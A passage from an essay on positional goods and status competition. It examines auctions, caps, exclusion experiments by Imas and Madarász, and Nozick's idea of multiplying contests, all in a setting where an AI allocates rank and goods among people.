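The auction does best because Ana's payment goes to someone, whereas her effort in the contest is lost. *Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao, 2024) proves a similar result for a large population. If the seller returns all the money, buyers do best on average when those who value status most get the highest places. If people have to compete through effort, which nobody can return, they do best on average with no ranking when few of them value status far more than the rest. When some people value it enormously, a full ranking is better on average, although it hurts those who care less. In the example, if first place were worth $20 to Ana, the contest of effort would give a total of $16, compared with $12 for the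 coin toss.

With only two bidders, Ben might bid more than $4 to increase his share of the proceeds, but in a large population no single bid would noticeably change anyone's share. This problem matters less than who keeps the money. If the AI's owner kept Ana's $4, she and Ben would do no better than in the contest of effort. Xiao also shows that a seller who keeps the money usually earns most by creating as many ranks as possible and shutting out the people who would pay least. For example, a company selling faster access to its AI could profit from adding priority levels even if this left its customers worse off on average.

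Auctions for position favour the rich, who can outbid others for a place they hardly care about. An AI could instead give everyone an equal number of tokens that buy only rank, so that people could save theirs for the contests that matter more to them. Some titles, such as a chess championship, can't be sold at all without losing their point, because players want to have won them.

A cap would suit such contests better. When Ana and Ben applied for the same job, their assistants each recommended ten hours of preparation, and 16 of the 20 hours they spent gave neither an advantage. An AI that served them both could limit each to two hours. The limit would have to cover every assistant they could use, or Ana would switch to one that offered more help. A cap isn't neutral either. A limit on campaign spending, for instance, tends to help the candidate voters already know.

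The choice between a charge, an auction and a cap can therefore affect who wins, but none of them shows who deserves to. An auction gives first place to the highest bidder, and a coin toss gives it to the luckier person. A uniform charge may not change the order. If Ana was $50 a week ahead of Ben before they both started working extra hours, she stayed $50 ahead while they worked them and will still be $50 ahead after a charge leads them both to stop. Stopping makes each of them $20 better off but doesn't satisfy Ben's wish to be first.

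## Whether standing can be supplied more widely

A tax can reduce what Ana and Ben spend on their race, but one of them still comes second. An AI might solve this problem if wealth made people care less about coming first, or if the AI could create enough contests for Ana and Ben to win one each.

### Whether wealth makes people less competitive

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute and relative ones. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever anyone else has. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs puts them above others. Keynes thought relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general standard of living. But he expected a century of growth to meet absolute needs, after which people would turn to other purposes and might work only fifteen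 hours a week.

Hirsch, by contrast, expected growth to intensify competition for positional goods. Incomes in rich countries have since grown about as much as Keynes expected, yet few people there work fifteen hours a week. This seems to support Hirsch, but people also kept working to pay for things like antibiotics and jet travel, which are worth having regardless of what other people have.

Forethought gives a reason to agree with Keynes about the very rich. Each extra dollar people spend on themselves usually benefits them less than the one before, whereas helping others loses its appeal more slowly, because there are always more people to help. Suppose Ana would rather give away the next dollar than spend it once she has spent $1 million on herself. With $2 million she gives away half, and with $1 billion she gives away 99.9%. Even someone with a weak wish to do good could therefore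 give away most of a huge fortune.

The same reasoning applies to any wish that more money keeps satisfying, even a selfish one. Forethought mentions people who might want to own galaxies as collector's items, and the rivals who compete over galaxy-sized works of art. It concludes that growing wealth will probably raise the share people spend on others, but that this is not a strong reason to expect them to spend most of their wealth that way.

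The outcome of the art example depends on what the rivals want. Suppose beating Ben is worth as much to Ana as giving away $10 million, the size of her lead doesn't matter, and every dollar she gives away matters equally to her. Then she will never spend more than $10 million on beating him, however rich she gets. But suppose she wants the largest possible lead, and each extra artwork is worth more to her than giving away what it cost. Then she will spend everything above her first million on art. If Ben feels the same way and is equally rich, neither will get ahead.

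### Paying for what others cannot have

Some people also value a thing more when others want it and can't get it. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, model this by adding a second term to what a good is worth to its owner:

v₁ + α(v₂ − v₁)

Here v₁ is what the good is worth to the owner in itself, v₂ is what it is worth to the excluded person who wants it most, and α measures how much the owner enjoys having what that person wants. The second term applies only if v₂ is larger than v₁. Suppose an art print is worth $4 to Ana and $6 to Ben, and α is 0.5. If Ben cannot buy one, Ana's print is worth $5 to her.

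In their first experiment, 118 people could use money they had just earned to buy a T-shirt designed for the study. Each wrote down the most they would pay and bought the shirt if a randomly drawn price was lower, so they had no reason to understate its value to them. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to exclude some people from buying: one in a group of four, two in a group of six and three in a group of eight. The median offer from those who could still buy was $5, twice the $2.50 that people offered when everyone could buy. The average rose by less, about 50%.

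The die made it clear that the exclusion had nothing to do with the shirt's quality. But people may have felt lucky to escape it, or behaved differently because the losers were in the room. Imas and Madarász therefore ran two later experiments online, where nobody knew anyone else. In one, people said how much they would pay for an art print in three situations, with one, two or three others who might be excluded. A computer would toss a coin for each of the others to decide whether that person could buy the print. Some people had learned that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did. They offered $3.67 on average when one person might miss out, and 68 cents more when three might. Among people who had learned that the others wanted the print no more than they did, offers did not rise with the number who might miss out.

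So buyers paid extra only when someone else stood to be disappointed, and not all of them did even then. Among those who knew that the others wanted the print as much as they did, 51% offered more as the number at risk rose, 29% didn't change their offer and 20% offered less.

In the last experiment, 100 people said what they would pay for a print if everyone could buy one, and what they would pay if 40 of them, chosen at random, could not. The median rose from $4 to $6. Imas later described this 50% increase in *What will be scarce?* as nearly doubling, which overstates it. A seller whose prints cost at least $2 each to make would have earned more by turning 40 people away than by selling to everyone.

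In this model, excluding one person can benefit any number of others. Suppose ten people each own a print they value at $4, Ben values one at $6, and α is again 0.5. Refusing to sell Ben a print costs him $6 but makes each of the other ten prints worth $1 more to its owner, a total gain of $10. An AI that added up these values would refuse him even if printing him a copy were free. With the researchers' rough estimate of α, about 0.9, the others would gain $18. Almost everyone could enjoy this kind of standing, but only if someone were deliberately excluded. Dworkin's filter would prevent this exclusion because it ignores preferences about what other people get.

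Two people can also exclude each other. Suppose Ana owns the only seascape, worth $4 to her and $6 to Ben, and Ben owns the only portrait, worth $4 to him and $6 to her. Because each owns something the other wants more, the value each puts on their own picture rises from $4 to $5. But if they swapped, each would have a picture worth $6 to them. Unless α is above 1, an AI serving them both should suggest the swap.

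### What stays scarce when machines make the goods

If machines can copy almost anything, an object's exclusivity has to come from something other than being hard to copy. Imas and Graelin Mandel let people bid for art prints, varying how much AI was said to have contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to the value of AI-generated art. Imas attributes the gap to people thinking of AI-generated work as something a machine could always reproduce, however few copies exist now.

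Imas expects this to shape the whole economy because, as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on things whose value depends on who provides them, such as teaching, therapy, live performance and handmade clothes. He cites research by Diego Comin and colleagues on the long shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services. They attributed over three quarters of the shift to people wanting different things as they got richer, and the rest to price changes. The richest fifth of American households already spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

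Other evidence that people prefer human work is mixed. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same painting less, and thought it less beautiful, if they believed a machine had made it. *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports a survey in which 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human. But people don't always act on such preferences. Stuff (2025) describes a study in which more than 650 people read a short story that ChatGPT had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. People said they preferred human stories, yet most spent as much time and money on the story when it was labelled as AI-written.

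Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) notes that a record 159 million people attended shows by the promoter Live Nation in 2025, as machine-made entertainment was becoming nearly free. This shows that people want to be there in person, but not that they want to outrank anyone. Most concertgoers probably enjoy the crowd, and a larger stadium would let more of them in, though the front row would still have to be small.

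The economist Philip Trammell objected to Imas's forecast in a comment on the essay. He wrote that since the Dark Ages, the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on things whose value depends on the person providing them. People are now hundreds of times richer, but they still spend almost none of their income on human performers, presumably because inventors kept creating other things to buy. So the habits of today's billionaires may be a poor guide to what everyone would buy with a billionaire's income in a world full of new inventions. Imas emphasises that his forecast covers much more than performers, including education, care, hospitality and similar work, which already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

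Trammell's objection is a good reason to doubt that human services will dominate spending. It is less reassuring about rivalry, because people can compete over new inventions as easily as old ones. If Imas is right, they will compete over human time, which economic growth can't increase. Ana can teach Ben the violin for an hour while he gives her his attention, and he can cook for her in return. But every hour of service one person receives is an hour another gives, so Ana and Ben can't both receive more hours than they give.

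### A hundred first places

An AI could try to give people more rankings instead of making them care less about rank. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested something like this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people's self-esteem depends on how they compare with others in ways they consider important. If a society removed one kind of inequality, such as in wealth, people would compare themselves in some other way. Nozick therefore thought it more promising for a society to have no common view of which qualities matter most. One person could then take pride in chess and another in gardening.

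Robert Frank's *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) considers whom people compare themselves with. A moderately good lawyer might rank near the bottom of a famous firm but near the top of a small one. In *Dunbar's Function* (2008), Yudkowsky applies a similar idea to whole communities. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar had estimated from primate brain sizes that people naturally live in groups of about 150. Someone in a small band has a fair chance of being the best at something, but in a world of billions almost everyone can find somebody better. Smaller communities might therefore make more people feel that they count.

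Suppose 1,000 people all want to be the best chess player they know. An AI could rank them together or divide them into 100 groups of ten.

| | One ranking of 1,000 | 100 rankings of ten |
|---|---|---|
| First places | 1 | 100 |
| Last places | 1 | 100 |
| Rivals each winner has beaten | 999 | 9 |
| Total for all winners | 999 | 900 |

Dividing 1,000 people into groups of ten raises the share who come first from 0.1% to 10%, but the share who come last rises just as much. If first place is worth 3 units, last place −1 and every other place 0, the division raises the total from 2 to 200. If first place is worth 1 and last place −3, it lowers the total from −2 to −200. The second case is a serious worry because the experiments with money suggested that more people hate being behind than love being ahead. Imas and Madarász also cite a finding by Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues that opposition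 to raising the minimum wage is strongest among people who earn just above it, as one would expect if they feared joining the lowest-paid.

Dividing people into smaller groups also achieves nothing if they care about how far above or below their group's average they are, because these gaps add up to zero in each small group, just as they did in the large one. If the value of a title depends on how many rivals the winner has beaten, the 100 small titles together are worth slightly less than the single large one.

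Adding more contests helps somewhat. Suppose each group of ten holds ten contests, in cooking, running, singing and so on. If everyone has an equal chance in each, about 65% of people will win at least one. With thirty contests, the figure is 96%. These figures are too high, because people who are good at one thing are often good at others. Everyone is also as likely to come last in at least one contest as to win one, so the plan works only if people care most about the contests they win.

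To some extent, people can choose what to care about. A bad singer, for example, may decide that singing doesn't matter. But if nobody else cares about a contest, winning it brings little esteem. Nozick wanted people to find qualities in themselves that at least some others also think important. Those others are likely to include people who tried to excel in the same way and failed. Being the best chess player in the village impresses people who care about chess, and some of them wanted to be the best themselves.

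People also have to agree to join groups in which they will rank low. Frank answers that employers can pay them to. Suppose Ana's work is worth $60 an hour to a firm and Ben's is worth $40. Ana would give up $5 an hour to be the senior of the two, and Ben would accept being the junior for an extra $3. If the firm pays her $56 and him $44, both prefer this to working among equals for $60 and $40. But if Ben needed more than an extra $5 to be the junior, no division of their combined $100 would suit them both.

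Without such payments, whoever ranks last has a reason to leave, and whoever ranks last after that has the same reason. If everyone who ranked last left to start a new group, the groups would shrink until everyone was first in a group of one.

### When local champions see each other

People must also compare themselves only with others in their own group. Nozick imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while everyone else in the village can sink only one. He and his neighbours think he is very good, until Jerry West, one of the best professionals of the time, comes along. Likewise, if the 100 local chess champions could see each other's results, 99 of them would learn that somebody was better. The Norwegian website that made neighbours' incomes easy to look up similarly affected people's sense of where they stood.

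An AI could protect local champions by hiding other groups' results, but this would keep the truth from people who might want it, and one curious member could undo the arrangement. People don't always need to be kept ignorant, though. The winner of a running club's annual race can be delighted even though she knows Olympic runners are faster, because she compares herself with the people she trains with. Luttmer found that neighbours' earnings mattered more to people who socialised with them, which suggests that contact matters as well as knowledge.

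Some people will still want the highest place. A player who wants to be world champion isn't satisfied by winning in a group of ten, and the AI can't create a second world title of equal worth just by giving it the same name. If two organisations each crown a world champion, fans usually want the two to play each other.

### Subordinates who are not people

An AI could also place each person in a group whose other members are all artificial characters. Ana could rule a simulated kingdom with thousands of subjects, and Ben could rule another. Each would rank first, and no human would have to rank below them. Whether this would satisfy Ana depends on whether she wants to feel superior, to be respected by people she regards as equals, or to actually be ahead of Ben.

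| What Ana gets | Feeling superior | Respect from equals | Being ahead of Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated kingdom she believes is real | Yes | No | No |
| A simulated kingdom she knows is artificial | Perhaps | No | No |
| Friends who admire her, though Ben is richer | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| More money than Ben, though neither of them knows it | No | No | Yes |

The first kingdom gives Ana the feeling only by deceiving her. Nozick objected to such arrangements by asking readers whether they would spend their lives connected to a machine that could give them any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel. He thought they would have reason to refuse, because people want to do certain things and not merely feel as if they had done them. If he was right, many people who want to win would refuse a convincing illusion of winning.

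Respect is also harder to simulate because its value depends on who gives it. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel describes a master who forces another person to serve him and recognise him as superior. The master gets little from this recognition because it comes from someone he doesn't regard as an equal. Artificial subjects built to admire Ana would give her even less, since their admiration would depend only on how the AI had designed them.

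Chess offers some evidence that people don't count machines as rivals. Computers have been far stronger than the best human players for years, but people still care who the human champion is. If players can ignore stronger machines, they will probably get little standing from outranking weaker ones. Nozick similarly observes that nobody builds self-esteem on having an opposable thumb, though most animals lack one. People do enjoy beating computer opponents, and a simulated kingdom might satisfy someone who mainly wants a challenge or a sense of power. Perhaps more people would accept such a kingdom than say they would, just as the readers in the ChatGPT study cared less about the label than they claimed.

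Imas and Madarász's experiments help with only part of the question. Participants in their online studies were anonymous, so they weren't paying extra for anyone's admiration. But they knew about the other participants only from the instructions, so they might have paid just as much if the instructions had convincingly described people who didn't exist.

If people do need the losers to be real, using artificial subjects poses a dilemma. Participants paid more to own a print only when the people who might miss out wanted it as much as they did, so a subject that wants nothing would presumably add nothing to Ana's pleasure. A subject that really wanted her place, and suffered from not having it, would be another being whose wishes the AI ought to consider, and the AI would have created thousands of these disappointed rivals to please one person. Designers might avoid the suffering by making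 subjects that enjoy being subordinate, but Forethought warns that creating such digital minds might be wrong even if they willingly accepted servitude, enjoyed it and never complained.

### Why nations and faiths cannot each win separately

Having more kinds of contests can help rival nations too. If Danes care most about handball and Swedes about ice hockey, both can be proud in the same year. But if a Dane wants Denmark to dominate Sweden politically and a Swede wants the reverse, they can't both get their wish. Splitting citizens into smaller groups wouldn't help, because both wishes are about the same two countries.

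Simulated victories would work even less well here. A Dane could enter a simulation in which Denmark had defeated Sweden, but the real Sweden would be as strong as before. A believer who wants to live among people of the same faith could be happy in a separate community, or even a separate galaxy, but a missionary who wants everyone to convert would still mind that unbelievers lived elsewhere. Filling his world with artificial believers would not convert them.

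Some national pride depends on keeping people out. In a 2023 Chicago Booth Review interview, *The Danger of Resentment and Social Exclusion*, Imas suggests that some people with low social status support nationalist policies partly because they enjoy knowing that immigrants want to come and cannot. People mostly want to move from poorer countries to richer ones, so citizens of richer countries get nearly all of this pleasure, though citizens of two countries could both get it if many people in each wanted to move to the other. If an AI made every country a good place to live, fewer foreigners would want to move, and citizens who had enjoyed keeping them out would lose that pleasure.
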